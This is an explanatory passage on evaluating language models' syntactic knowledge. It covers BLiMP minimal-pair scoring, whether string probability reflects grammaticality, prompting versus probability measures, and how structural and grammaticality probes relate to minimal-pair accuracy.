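Random guessing passes about 25 percent of items overall, and 5-gram models do no better. Hu and colleagues found that perplexity poorly predicted neural models' scores. As on the agreement tests, recurrent neural network grammars scored higher on average than ordinary LSTMs despite their worse perplexity. But suites like these take a lot of work to design, and they cover only 16 of the 47 phenomena in a standard syntax textbook. BLiMP uses simpler comparisons and far more items.

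### How BLiMP works

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each, grouped into 12 categories. Linguists wrote a template for each set, and a program filled it from a vocabulary of over 3,000 words, using the vocabulary's annotations to keep the rest of each sentence grammatical. The two sentences in a pair have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item, so neither length nor word choice should decide the result.

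An earlier benchmark, CoLA, has about 10,000 sentences from linguistics publications, labeled for acceptability. To use it, researchers have to train a classifier on some of the labels, which makes it hard to separate what the language model had already learned from what the classifier learned. Probes have the same problem. BLiMP avoids it because the language model needs no further training.

A sentence's score is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, and the model gets a pair right if the acceptable sentence has the higher score:

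$$\log P(s_{\text{acceptable}})>\log P(s_{\text{unacceptable}})$$

The example below uses the BLiMP pair "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". The probabilities are invented, and the logarithms are to base 10.

| Token | Probability, acceptable | Log | Probability, unacceptable | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| These | 0.01 | −2.0 | 0.01 | −2.0 |
| casseroles | 0.0001 | −4.0 | 0.0001 | −4.0 |
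| disgust / disgusts | 0.002 | −2.7 | 0.0005 | −3.3 |
| Kayla | 0.001 | −3.0 | 0.002 | −2.7 |
| . | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| **Sum** | | **−12.0** | | **−12.3** |

The model passes, since −12.0 is higher than −12.3. It gave the right verb form four times the probability of the wrong one, but "Kayla" was twice as likely after the wrong form, which halved the advantage. If "Kayla" had been five times as likely after the wrong form, the model would have failed despite giving the right verb form a higher probability.

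Warstadt and colleagues compared whole-sentence scoring with methods that, like the 2016 agreement test, stop at the critical word. Transformer-XL, an early language model with the same basic architecture as BERT, did much worse on both kinds of agreement when scored on the whole sentence. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, did better on some pronoun items with whole-sentence scoring. The methods gave similar results when averaged over many sets, so the choice of method matters more for single phenomena than for the overall score.

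The choice of verb also affects agreement scores. An agreement test might measure whether a model can inflect any verb correctly in a given sentence, or whether the verbs it is likely to produce there are correct. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) separated the two in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*. They found that hand-made pairs overestimate the first ability, but that models scored up to 40 percent better on verbs they predicted as likely in context. A high score on common verbs may therefore describe a model's usual output well without showing that it has a general rule.

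### Which parts of grammar models get right

Warstadt and colleagues had 20 native speakers choose between the two sentences in each of five pairs from every set. The majority choice matched the intended answer 96.4 percent of the time, and individual choices matched it 88.6 percent of the time. The researchers compared four models' scores with the individual figure, and the table gives the scores of two of those models.

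| Category | Example pair | LSTM | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | Many girls insulted themselves / herself. | 91.7 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Determiner-noun agreement | Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs. | 85.4 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla. | 80.1 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Irregular forms | Aaron broke / broken the unicycle. | 89.1 | 84.1 | 97.0 |
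| Ellipsis | … one important book and Stacey cleans a few / … one book and Stacey cleans a few important. | 67.6 | 86.6 | 85.0 |
| Filler-gap | Brett knew what / that many waiters find. | 73.9 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Control and raising | There was bound / unable to be a fish escaping. | 67.0 | 80.5 | 83.9 |
| Binding | Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself. | 73.5 | 80.1 | 87.3 |
| Negative polarity items | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over. | 51.7 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
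| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark. | 73.2 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys. | 64.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Island effects | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 46.6 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| **Overall** | | **69.8** | **81.5** | **88.6** |

GPT-2 scored above people on two kinds of agreement and on ellipsis. It was weakest on islands, which are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot move out of. In the example, "which" cannot move to the front of the question without "bikes". The five-word baseline scored 61.2 percent overall, so a model can solve only a small part of BLiMP from frequent word sequences.

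A good category score can hide a consistent failure. Filler-gap items test the link between a question word and the empty position it belongs to, such as the missing object after "find" in the table. All the models more or less succeeded when the unacceptable sentence lacked a needed gap, but they failed when it had an extra one. A model that had learned how question words and gaps go together should have succeeded in both cases. Likewise, GPT-2's 89 percent on subject-verb agreement averages over easy and hard sentences, and its accuracy was 22 points lower when there was an attractor.

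Warstadt and colleagues also trained LSTMs and Transformer-XL models on increasing amounts of Wikipedia text. If the trend in accuracy continued, these models would need well over $10^{20}$ tokens to match humans on islands and negative polarity items. That forecast was a poor guide to other models. GPT-2, which the researchers estimated had seen only about 8 billion tokens, was already well above chance on both phenomena.

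*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on the syntactic abilities of transformers such as BERT and GPT-2. The search for articles ended in July 2025. Of these articles, 25 report BLiMP scores, and 11 of those give scores by category. The best model matched or exceeded human accuracy in 7 of the 11 categories the review reports. The average over all models was 72 percent. GPT-2 had scored almost ten points higher in 2019, so the average must include many weaker models and is a poor guide to how well the best ones perform.

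The differences between categories have lasted. In the review, the median score is above 85 percent for every kind of agreement but below 75 percent for binding, argument structure, negative polarity items, control and raising, quantifiers, and islands, most of which depend on meaning as well as form. Ellipsis is an exception, but BLiMP contains only a narrow kind of ellipsis, which may be easy to get right. Probing studies in the same review show no clear difference between phenomena. Models that do well in one category usually do well in the others, with quantifiers as the main exception. This fits a general ability better than a collection of separate tricks, although more training data could improve separate tricks at the same time.

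"Human level" is a fairly lenient standard here, since the human figures come from individual crowd workers who presumably made some careless mistakes. BLiMP also leaves out anything that doesn't fit into a minimal pair, and it weights all 67 sets equally. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes BLiMP's templates for producing sentences with implausible meanings and little structural variety. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that some sentences are implausible ("Sam ran around some glaciers") but point out that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible. This reasonably answers the objection about meaning but not the one about variety, because 1,000 pairs from one template may amount to much less than 1,000 independent tests.

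The evidence for other languages is more mixed. Graichen and colleagues collected over 1,500 accuracy scores from 76 studies in 113 languages, leaving out benchmarks such as BLiMP. They sorted the languages into levels by how much digital text and software support each has, and accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher at each successive level. Agreement was again easier than average, while negation and argument structure were harder. However, 77 percent of the agreement scores came from a single source, MultiBLiMP. Of the 337 articles, 69 percent deal with English alone.

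### Does probability measure grammar?

The scoring rule treats higher probability as a sign of better grammar, but probability also depends on a sentence's topic and how common its words are. Chomsky illustrated this in 1957 with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but very improbable. The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that the distinction between likely and grammatical is "entirely foreign" to language models, as Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) report in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*. Leivada, Dentella and Günther added in 2024 that people can judge a sentence on its own. They argued that if probability reflected grammar, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

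No probability threshold can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones for a model that gives every sentence a nonzero probability, even if the model has learned the grammar perfectly. Grammatical sentences can be any length, and longer ones are generally less probable. For any ungrammatical sentence, there are therefore infinitely many grammatical ones with a lower probability.

Hu and colleagues went further and worked out when a comparison of probabilities is informative. They assume that a speaker has a message $m$ in mind and puts it into words either correctly ($g=1$) or with an error ($g=0$). The probability of a sentence $s$ is then

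$$P(s)=\sum_{m}\sum_{g\in\{0,1\}}P(s\mid m,g)\,P(g\mid m)\,P(m)$$

Suppose errors are rare and occur with probability $\epsilon$. A grammatical sentence $s$ nearly always comes from its own message, so its probability is close to that of the message. An ungrammatical sentence $s'$ can only come from an error, most likely a single slip in expressing a nearby message. This gives

$$\log P(s)\approx\log P(m),\qquad \log P(s')\approx\log P(m)+\log\epsilon+\log A$$

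The term $A$ covers the number of possible errors and the probability of other messages that could have led to $s'$ by a single error. Hu and colleagues assume it is roughly constant. Subtracting one line from the other removes $\log P(m)$ and leaves the drop in log probability due to the error. If the two sentences express different messages, their message probabilities no longer cancel. "He went to the store herself" may be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store herself" because people say "he" much more often than "Cordelia".

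GPT-2 assigned "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", which differs by only one letter. The ungrammatical sentence is also one letter away from "The moon emerges", which is much more common because Earth has only one moon.

Hu and colleagues tested three predictions of the framework on about 280,000 English and Chinese pairs from datasets including BLiMP and SyntaxGym. They used two models per language, the largest being Llama-3-70B.

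| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair are correlated, and less so when their meanings differ more. | Largely confirmed in both languages. |
| The difference in log probability within a pair correlates with the difference in people's acceptability ratings, and again less so when the meanings differ more. | The correlation appeared in both languages. The weakening appeared in English but not clearly in Chinese. |
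| Probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly once they are no longer in pairs. | Confirmed for English. The models got about 80 percent of pairs right, but separation never exceeded 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. |

The separation score is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Adjusting for sentence length, or for both length and word frequency, helped a little but did not solve the problem.

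These results support the use of minimal pairs to different degrees. The correlation within pairs is weak evidence for this theory, because two sentences that share nearly all their words would probably have correlated probabilities under many theories. The critics also found poor separation, so that result does not decide between the two sides, although the framework explains why it need not count against a model. The match with human ratings is the most informative result, because people rated each sentence on its own. The Chinese test of this match was small, with at most 213 pairs.

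The reply also leaves part of Katzir's objection unanswered. People can judge a sentence to be odd but grammatical, and a single probability does not capture that distinction. Hu and colleagues answer that a fair test has to suit whatever it is testing, and that language models learn to predict text, not to rate sentences in isolation. That seems right if the question is whether a model is sensitive to a rule, but it is less convincing if the claim is that the model has a grammar like a person's. Some linguists reject that larger claim on other grounds, and a higher BLiMP score would not settle the dispute. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) argues that human language is a computational system that works in a fundamentally different way from models of word strings.

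### Asking a model for a judgment

Another way to test a model is to ask it directly about a sentence. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) did this with three OpenAI models and 80 people in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*. According to Leivada, they asked only whether a sentence was grammatically correct. People mostly answered correctly, while the models made many errors, tended to say "yes" regardless of the sentence, and often changed their answers when asked again.

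To answer such a question, a model must have learned the grammar, what "grammatical" means, and how to report a judgment. A model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical" could learn the same sentence patterns and still be unable to answer. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, call these answers metalinguistic judgments. The usual, direct method compares the model's probabilities for "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The metalinguistic version quotes the same words in a question about which word is likely to follow, then compares the probabilities of the two verbs as answers.

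Hu and Levy ran both methods on six models, three from OpenAI and three from Google's Flan-T5 family. To test grammar, they used 390 BLiMP pairs and 345 pairs adapted from SyntaxGym. In one set of prompts, the model had to answer whether a single sentence was good English. In another, it had to choose the better sentence of a pair. For the yes-or-no prompts, accuracy was the average of the scores on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so a model that always answered "yes" would get 50 percent.

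Comparing probabilities directly gave the best results in nearly every case, and in both grammar experiments. Prompts worked better when they showed both sentences, at least for models that scored above chance. The less a prompt resembled ordinary next-word prediction, the more weakly its results correlated with the direct ones. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about grammar is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the rule. This weakens the case made by Dentella and colleagues, and the part of Katzir's that relied on asking ChatGPT which of two sentences was better.

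Hu and Levy suggest treating the probabilities as a model's competence and its answers as its performance. Linguists use these terms to distinguish what speakers know from what they do on a given occasion. Katzir rejects the comparison, arguing that people can correct a mistake when they have more time, but a language model's failures come directly from what it has learned. Hu and Levy reply that models sometimes do correct such errors, for instance after seeing examples or when they can write out their reasoning first.

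Hu and Levy's experiment used only three types of prompt and gave no worked examples, and all six models are now old. Newer models may well give better answers. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) made the same comparison and concluded that the extra demands of prompting hide abilities in smaller models, which suggests that the gap shrinks as models grow. The comparison is difficult to make for many of the strongest models because BLiMP's scoring rule requires token probabilities that their developers withhold. OpenAI, for example, stopped providing the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its GPT-3.5 models.

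## Do syntax probes predict minimal-pair scores?

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) found no reliable relationship between syntax-probe accuracy and minimal-pair scores across 32 models. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) probed 25 models for whether a sentence is grammatical, and found some sign of this information in all of them, though not much in the smallest. The results are compatible because the two kinds of probe predict different things, and because only Agarwal and colleagues tested whether differences in probe accuracy between models match differences in their minimal-pair scores.

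### How a structural probe works

Agarwal and colleagues used probes that predict a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "The guests who conceal every waiter donate", the subject "guests" and its verb "donate" are one link apart, although four words separate them. "Waiter" and "donate" are next to each other in the sentence but three links apart, because the path runs through "conceal" and "guests".

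Hewitt and Manning introduced the structural probe in 2019 to test whether distances between a model's internal states match these tree distances. It works as follows:

1. The model processes a sentence, and the researcher records the state $h_i$ of each word at one layer.
2. A matrix $B$ maps each state to a shorter vector, with 256 numbers in this study.
3. The squared distance between two mapped vectors is the probe's estimate of the tree distance between the two words:

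$$\hat d_{ij}=\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert_2^2$$

4. Training adjusts $B$ to reduce the average difference between these estimates and the true distances.
5. For a new sentence, a standard algorithm finds the tree that connects all the words with the smallest total estimated distance (the minimum spanning tree). It can do this by adding the shortest link first and then the next shortest, skipping any link that would close a loop.
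6. The score is the share of correct links that appear in this tree.

The example sentence has seven words and therefore six links. Suppose the probe gets two of them wrong (these mistakes are invented):

| Correct link | In the probe's tree? |
|---|---|
| The – guests | Yes |
| guests – conceal | No, it has guests – who |
| who – conceal | Yes |
| conceal – waiter | Yes |
| every – waiter | Yes |
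| guests – donate | No, it has waiter – donate |

The score is 4/6, or 67 percent. It ignores each link's direction and grammatical type. It also weights all links equally, although only the last one in the table shows which noun "donate" must agree with.

Agarwal and colleagues trained their probes on about 40,000 newspaper sentences, using dependency trees from an automatic parser. They trained a structural probe for every layer of every model and kept the best one. They also used two variants. The orthogonal structural probe replaces $B$ with a rotation and then stretches or shrinks each dimension. The head-word probe also predicts the direction of each dependency by choosing, for each word, the word it depends on. The team then ran all three probes on the acceptable sentence of every BLiMP pair. The probes scored in a similar range on BLiMP and on newspaper text, so the artificial sentences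 do not seem to have hurt their performance.

### The control probe

Even if models with higher syntax-probe scores also had higher BLiMP scores, syntax might not be the reason. A model with richer internal states could do well on both measures even if its representation of sentence structure had no effect on its choices between sentences. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe that tests a model's states on a task unrelated to sentence structure.

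The control probe predicts distances between words' GloVe vectors. GloVe is an older method that gives each word one vector regardless of context, and its vectors mostly reflect meaning. The researchers used only pairs of words with the same part of speech, so that the probe could not succeed by separating nouns from verbs. The probe's score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual GloVe distances.

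To check the design, they had GPT-4o write ten sentences for each of 500 words, using the word in different contexts. A word's internal state varied from sentence to sentence, but almost none of this variation remained after the control probe's mapping. The probe therefore discards most of what the context contributes, including the word's place in the sentence.

### Results across 32 models

The 32 models ranged from 14 million to 8 billion parameters and included GPT-2, Llama, RoBERTa and T5. Each model contributed one data point, consisting of its average probe score $x$ and its BLiMP accuracy $y$. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a straight line to these points:

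$$y=\beta_0+\beta_1x+\epsilon$$

The slope $\beta_1$ shows how much BLiMP accuracy rises with the probe score. Adjusted R-squared is roughly the share of the variation in BLiMP accuracy that the line explains, with a correction that can make it slightly negative.

| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
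| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, at the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, at the head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model whose structural probe found 10 percentage points more of the links scored on average 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. If there were no relationship, a slope at least this far from zero would occur about 12 percent of the time. The line explains about 5 percent of the variation in BLiMP scores. The control probe did about as well at the same layers, and when the regression included both probes, the structural probe's slope fell to 0.109. The only significant slope in the table is for a control probe, and it is very small.

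The researchers also ran the regression separately for 13 grammatical phenomena, a slightly finer division than BLiMP's 12 categories. The structural probe's slope was −0.108 for subject-verb agreement, where sentence structure should matter a great deal, and −0.028 for filler-gap items, but neither slope was significant. The only significant results for any syntax probe were on anaphor agreement, where a model must choose between forms such as "themselves" and "herself". The structural probe had a slope of 0.165 (p = 0.019) there and explained about 27 percent of the variation, while the orthogonal probe explained about 36 percent.

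Agarwal and colleagues distrust this result because the control probe, which was designed to ignore grammar, produced a similar one. The control probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular forms ("Aaron broke / broken the unicycle") and explained about 30 percent of the variation. With this many tests, an isolated match between a probe and a phenomenon can easily be an accident, even after correcting for the number of tests. The head-word probe did not show the anaphor effect either.

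Without the correction, five phenomena would have passed the usual 0.05 threshold for the structural probe. Three had positive slopes (anaphor agreement, binding and negative polarity items) and two had negative slopes (ellipsis and the rules on which kinds of subject a verb allows). Negative slopes of that size would be surprising if probe scores measured a general ability that BLiMP also measures. They suggest, though, that something more than random noise may be affecting the results for individual phenomena.

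### Individual links and sentences

A probe's score for the whole syntax tree might hide a relationship with minimal-pair scores because most links in the tree are irrelevant to a given pair. To choose between "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and "The prints of every vase aggravates Nina", a model has to identify "prints" as the subject of the verb, but the link between "every" and "vase" doesn't matter. Agarwal and colleagues called the relevant link the critical edge and tested it on four difficult BLiMP sets, two for subject-verb agreement and two for filler-gap items. They dropped pairs in which the parser's scheme had no direct link between the two relevant words, which left between 236 and 972 pairs per set.

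For each pair, the researchers recorded whether the structural probe found the critical edge and whether the model preferred the acceptable sentence. In three of the four sets, these two outcomes matched for only 40 to 60 percent of pairs in most models. They concluded that finding the critical edge does not predict success on the pair.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the match rate depends heavily on how often each outcome occurs. Suppose the probe finds the edge in 90 percent of pairs and the model gets 50 percent of them right. The match rate must then fall between 40 and 60 percent, and it reaches 60 only if the probe finds the edge in every pair the model gets right. A measure that accounts for both rates would be more informative, such as the model's accuracy on pairs where the probe finds the edge compared with its accuracy on the rest.

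Another of their tests avoids this problem. For each model and each of the 67 BLiMP sets, they compared the average probe score on pairs the model got right with the average on pairs it got wrong. At least one model had significantly higher probe scores on the pairs it got right in 26 sets, but five or more of the 32 models did in only 8 sets. Within a single model, then, better-recovered trees sometimes go with correct choices, but usually the test detects no such link. Sentences from one template also have very similar trees, so the test has little variation to work with.

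### What a 32-model regression can rule out

The 32 models differ little on either measure, with overall BLiMP accuracy from about 78 to 86 percent and structural probe scores from about 65 to 80 percent. With so little variation, noise can easily hide a real relationship. With 32 data points, a correlation also has to be above about 0.35 to reach significance. The reported slope and p-value imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the slope from about −0.04 to 0.30. At the upper end, the 15-point spread in probe scores would correspond to a 4.5-point difference on BLiMP, more than half of the total spread. The study therefore rules out a strong relationship among these models but not a moderate one.

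The data points are not fully independent either. The study includes four sizes each of GPT-2, Pythia and T5, and five Llama models. Models in the same family usually share their architecture and much of their training data, so these 32 models provide less information than 32 unrelated ones would.

Of the 32 models, 21 predict text from left to right. The other 11 need a substitute for ordinary sentence probability, which adds up how well the model predicts each token from the rest of the sentence. Graichen and colleagues found that models that use words on both sides tend to score higher on BLiMP than left-to-right models. Part of the variation in BLiMP scores may therefore come from architecture and scoring method, which a regression on probe scores alone does not separate out.

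Adding much weaker models would probably produce a correlation, because a network that has learned almost nothing should fail both tests. But that correlation would not help anyone choose between two competent models by their probe results. The narrow range is realistic for that choice, which makes the negative result useful. Agarwal and colleagues recommend establishing a model's grammatical ability with tests like BLiMP instead of syntax probes, which seems right whenever the question is how the model will behave.

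### Errors that belong to the probe

Low scores can also come from the probe instead of the model. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested structural probes on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT, using web text and 80,000 constructed sentences. The probes tended to link words that are close together. When adverbs separated the subject from its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy also fell for links deep in the syntax tree. The predictability of the words made little difference.

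Even one prepositional phrase could cause errors in an extended version of the structural probe. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", it tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as "keys". Results from a tree probe can therefore make modern models appear to confuse the subject with the nearest noun, although similar models do well on agreement tests with attractors. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training data join neighboring words, so the probe itself may have learned to favor such links. They also allow that a linear probe may distort a nonlinear encoding, or that the models may represent some structures poorly.

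In the same study, the probe did worse when the subject and the attractor had the same number. Such sentences are easier in an agreement test because both nouns require the same verb form. Sentences that are harder for the probe can thus be easier for the model, which would weaken any match between their errors.

A probe's accuracy also depends on the type of grammatical link. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, split structural-probe scores by grammatical relation in five models. The probes did best on fixed expressions and small closed classes of words, and worst on links between clauses, such as the one from "burned" to "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". They did better on objects than on subjects. The distance between the linked words and the variety of words that serve as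 the head predicted most of the variation. A probe's average score over all these relations is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the single link that decides an agreement item.

One way to avoid these problems is to compare conditions within a single probe. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) does this with 13 structural probes that recover 56 to 67 percent of links. It measures how each probe's estimated distances change between sentence types, so the results do not depend on the probes being equally accurate.

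Even an accurate probe might miss the information a model uses. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues showed in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* that models store syntactic information redundantly, so a probe may learn to decode one copy while the model uses another. When they redesigned their probes to account for all the copies, they found evidence that models use syntax where earlier methods had found none.

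Interventions can reveal such use even without a correlation across models, as they did in the experiments on number agreement. Agarwal and colleagues found no relationship between probe scores and performance on filler-gap items, but *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar intervention result for these items. Strengthening the output of three attention heads in Pythia 1B kept accuracy the same or raised it. This suggests that some internal mechanism matters for filler-gap items, although it doesn't show that the mechanism represents a dependency tree.

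### A probe for grammaticality itself

Li and Kim left trees aside and asked whether grammatical and ungrammatical sentences occupy different regions of a model's internal states. Their mean-difference probe (they call it a mass-mean probe) is about as simple as a probe can be. It takes the state at the last token of each sentence, usually the period, and averages these states separately for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The difference between the two averages gives a direction:

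$$\theta=\mu_{\text{grammatical}}-\mu_{\text{ungrammatical}}$$

Before computing $\theta$, Li and Kim subtract from each state the average state for its token, so that the result doesn't depend on whether the token is a period or a question mark. The probe then classifies a new sentence with state $x$ as grammatical if $\theta^{\top}x>0$. For example, if states had only two numbers, with averages of (1, 0.5) for grammatical sentences and (−1, −0.5) for ungrammatical ones, $\theta$ would be (2, 1). A new sentence with state (0.5, −0.4) would get 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the probe would classify it as grammatical.

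This method involves no optimization, so the probe can learn little of the task by itself. For a model whose states have 4,096 numbers, $\theta$ also has 4,096, while the structural probe's matrix has about a million.

Li and Kim computed $\theta$ from example sentences in linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on BLiMP. They did this for 25 models from the GPT-2, Llama, OLMo, Pythia and Qwen3 families. A probe counted as successful on a BLiMP set if its accuracy was significantly higher than that of a probe with shuffled labels and the difference was at least 5 percentage points. Probes succeeded on 9 of the 67 sets (13.4 percent) for Pythia with 14 million parameters, the fewest of any model, and on 63 (94.0 percent) for Qwen3 with 14 billion, the most. For every other model, they succeeded on at least 27 sets.

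An accuracy of only about 55 percent can count as "success". Even in five of the strongest models, accuracy on English averaged only about 67 percent. But the probe was trained on one collection of sentences and worked on another with different sentence types, so it is very unlikely to have relied on the wording of BLiMP's templates.

Li and Kim also computed $\theta$ from one BLiMP set at a time and tested it on 40 sets. Excluding tests on the same phenomenon lowered the average success rate at the end of the sentence by only 2.2 percentage points. A direction learned from negative polarity items, for example, therefore often also separated grammatical from ungrammatical agreement. Accuracy was still an average of 6.6 points higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena. Just before the word where the two sentences of a pair diverge in grammaticality, the probe detected no signal, as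 expected of a valid test.

### Probe scores and probability scores compared

The mean-difference probe can also be tested on BLiMP directly, by counting a pair as correct if the probe gives the acceptable sentence the higher score. Depending on the model, its accuracy was between 13.4 percentage points lower and 6.9 points higher than that of the usual comparison of probabilities. Comparing probabilities worked much better in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed with size, and the probe did better in some of the larger models. The difference in accuracy (probe minus probability comparison) had a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of the parameter count.

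A small model can therefore assign higher probability to the right sentence even if its final state does not clearly encode grammaticality, because the two measures use different parts of the computation. A sentence's probability combines the predictions at every word, so an error lowers it as soon as the error appears. The probe uses only the model's state at the last token. Predicting "donate" correctly does not obviously require the model to store, two words later, whether the sentence contained a mistake.

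The gap also depends on the choice of probe. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression probes and selected the best layer for each model, usually one in the middle, whereas Li and Kim always used the last layer. Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books as grammatical examples, and made ungrammatical ones by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. These crude errors are very different from BLiMP's, but the probes still got more BLiMP pairs right than probabilities did in all six models. The probes got 84 percent right for Llama 3.2 1B and 88 percent for Gemma 2 9B, compared with 79 and 75 percent for probabilities.

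Part of this advantage may come from how the baseline was scored. Wang and colleagues divided each log probability by sentence length, and on that measure Gemma 2 2B also scored only 75 percent. Agarwal and colleagues tested 32 models, including Gemma 2 2B, without this adjustment, and none scored much below 78 percent. The probes' advantage also depended on the phenomenon. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probe was right on 87 percent of negative polarity pairs, compared with 71 percent for probability, but on ellipsis it was right on 77 percent, compared with 89 percent for probability.

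The probes' advantage over probabilities is clearer when sentences are judged individually rather than in pairs. On Hu and colleagues' separation scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probabilities scored about 0.6 on BLiMP and the probes scored between 0.71 and 0.79. A model's states can therefore encode the distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences even when its probabilities separate them poorly.

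### Grammaticality or just probability?

Grammatical sentences tend to be more probable than ungrammatical ones, so a probe that merely detected improbable text could look like a grammaticality probe. Li and Kim tested this by reversing the usual association in the training data, taking grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that tracked probability would then have learned the wrong rule and scored at chance or below. But average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model, and in some models it rose.

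This is strong evidence against overall probability as the explanation, but weaker evidence against the narrower possibility that the probe detects words that are surprising in context. The framework of Hu and colleagues implies that the probability of a whole sentence depends largely on its message. Choosing improbable grammatical sentences may therefore mostly select unusual messages, while the ungrammatical sentences still contain a surprising error.

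Experiments on plausibility address this alternative, since implausible words are also surprising. Li and Kim's grammaticality probes succeeded in 56 percent of tests between grammatical datasets, but in only 11 percent of tests on other contrasts, such as plausible against implausible events or true against false statements. When Li and Kim trained probes on plausible sentences and tested them on implausible ones, accuracy in detecting grammatical errors fell by only about one point. They also removed from $\theta$ the direction it shared with these other contrasts, and the probes still worked nearly as well, except in some smaller models.

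Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their probes did worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, and on BLiMP the correlation between probe scores and length-adjusted log probabilities was only 0.23 to 0.31. These results count against Katzir's view that language models lack a distinction between likely and grammatical. However, they show only that the distinction can be decoded from a model's states, not that it affects what the model writes. Neither study changed the states along the probe's direction to see whether the model's preferences changed.

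### Why both results can hold

| | Agarwal and colleagues | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| What the probe predicts | Which words in a sentence are linked | Whether a sentence is grammatical |
| BLiMP sentences it processes | Acceptable ones only | Acceptable and unacceptable ones |
| Main comparison | Probe scores and BLiMP scores across 32 models | Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences within each of 25 models |
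| Main result | No reliable relationship | Success on 13.4 to 94.0 percent of BLiMP sets |

A dependency tree alone does not determine whether a sentence is grammatical. "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and "The prints of every vase aggravates Nina" have the same links, so a perfect tree probe would produce the same tree for both. To choose between them, a model also has to represent the number of "prints" and apply the agreement rule. It could represent the tree accurately and still fail at either step. It could also get the number right without using a full tree. The grammaticality probe tests for the outcome of these steps, which is much closer to what BLiMP measures.

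BLiMP scores can also vary across models for reasons unrelated to syntax trees. For example, all 32 models could represent trees well enough for BLiMP and use them, but differ in how well they have learned irregular plurals and rare words. The regression would then find no correlation between probe scores and BLiMP scores, even though every model depended on its trees. So a tree probe's score is not a substitute for a grammar test, but the missing correlation does not show that models ignore syntactic structure.

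The two studies do make different recommendations. Agarwal and colleagues treat tests of behavior as the gold standard, while Li and Kim argue that probabilities alone may underestimate the grammatical distinctions a model represents, and recommend using both measures. Both recommendations are reasonable for different purposes. When the model gets a sentence pair wrong and the probe gets it right, the model's behavior is still in error, but the probe's result suggests that the cause is not a complete lack of the relevant information.

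Researchers don't yet know how dependency trees and grammaticality are connected inside a model. Li and Kim suggest testing whether structural probes fail on the sentences that their own probe classifies as ungrammatical. Diego-Simón and colleagues found a first hint that they might. Their tree probe made more errors on the subject-verb link when the verb had the wrong form, even though the correct tree was the same.

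## Hypothesis-only and corrupted-input tests of inference datasets

Some behavioral tests remove information that a person would need and check whether the model is still accurate. The simplest such test in natural language inference (NLI) deletes the premise. Nobody can tell whether "A man is sleeping" follows from a premise they haven't read, so a model that sees only hypotheses should do little better than guessing. In 2018, two research teams found that such models do far better than guessing on the largest NLI datasets. This revealed a problem with the data, but further experiments were needed to measure how much ordinary NLI models depend on it.

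### Predicting the label without the premise

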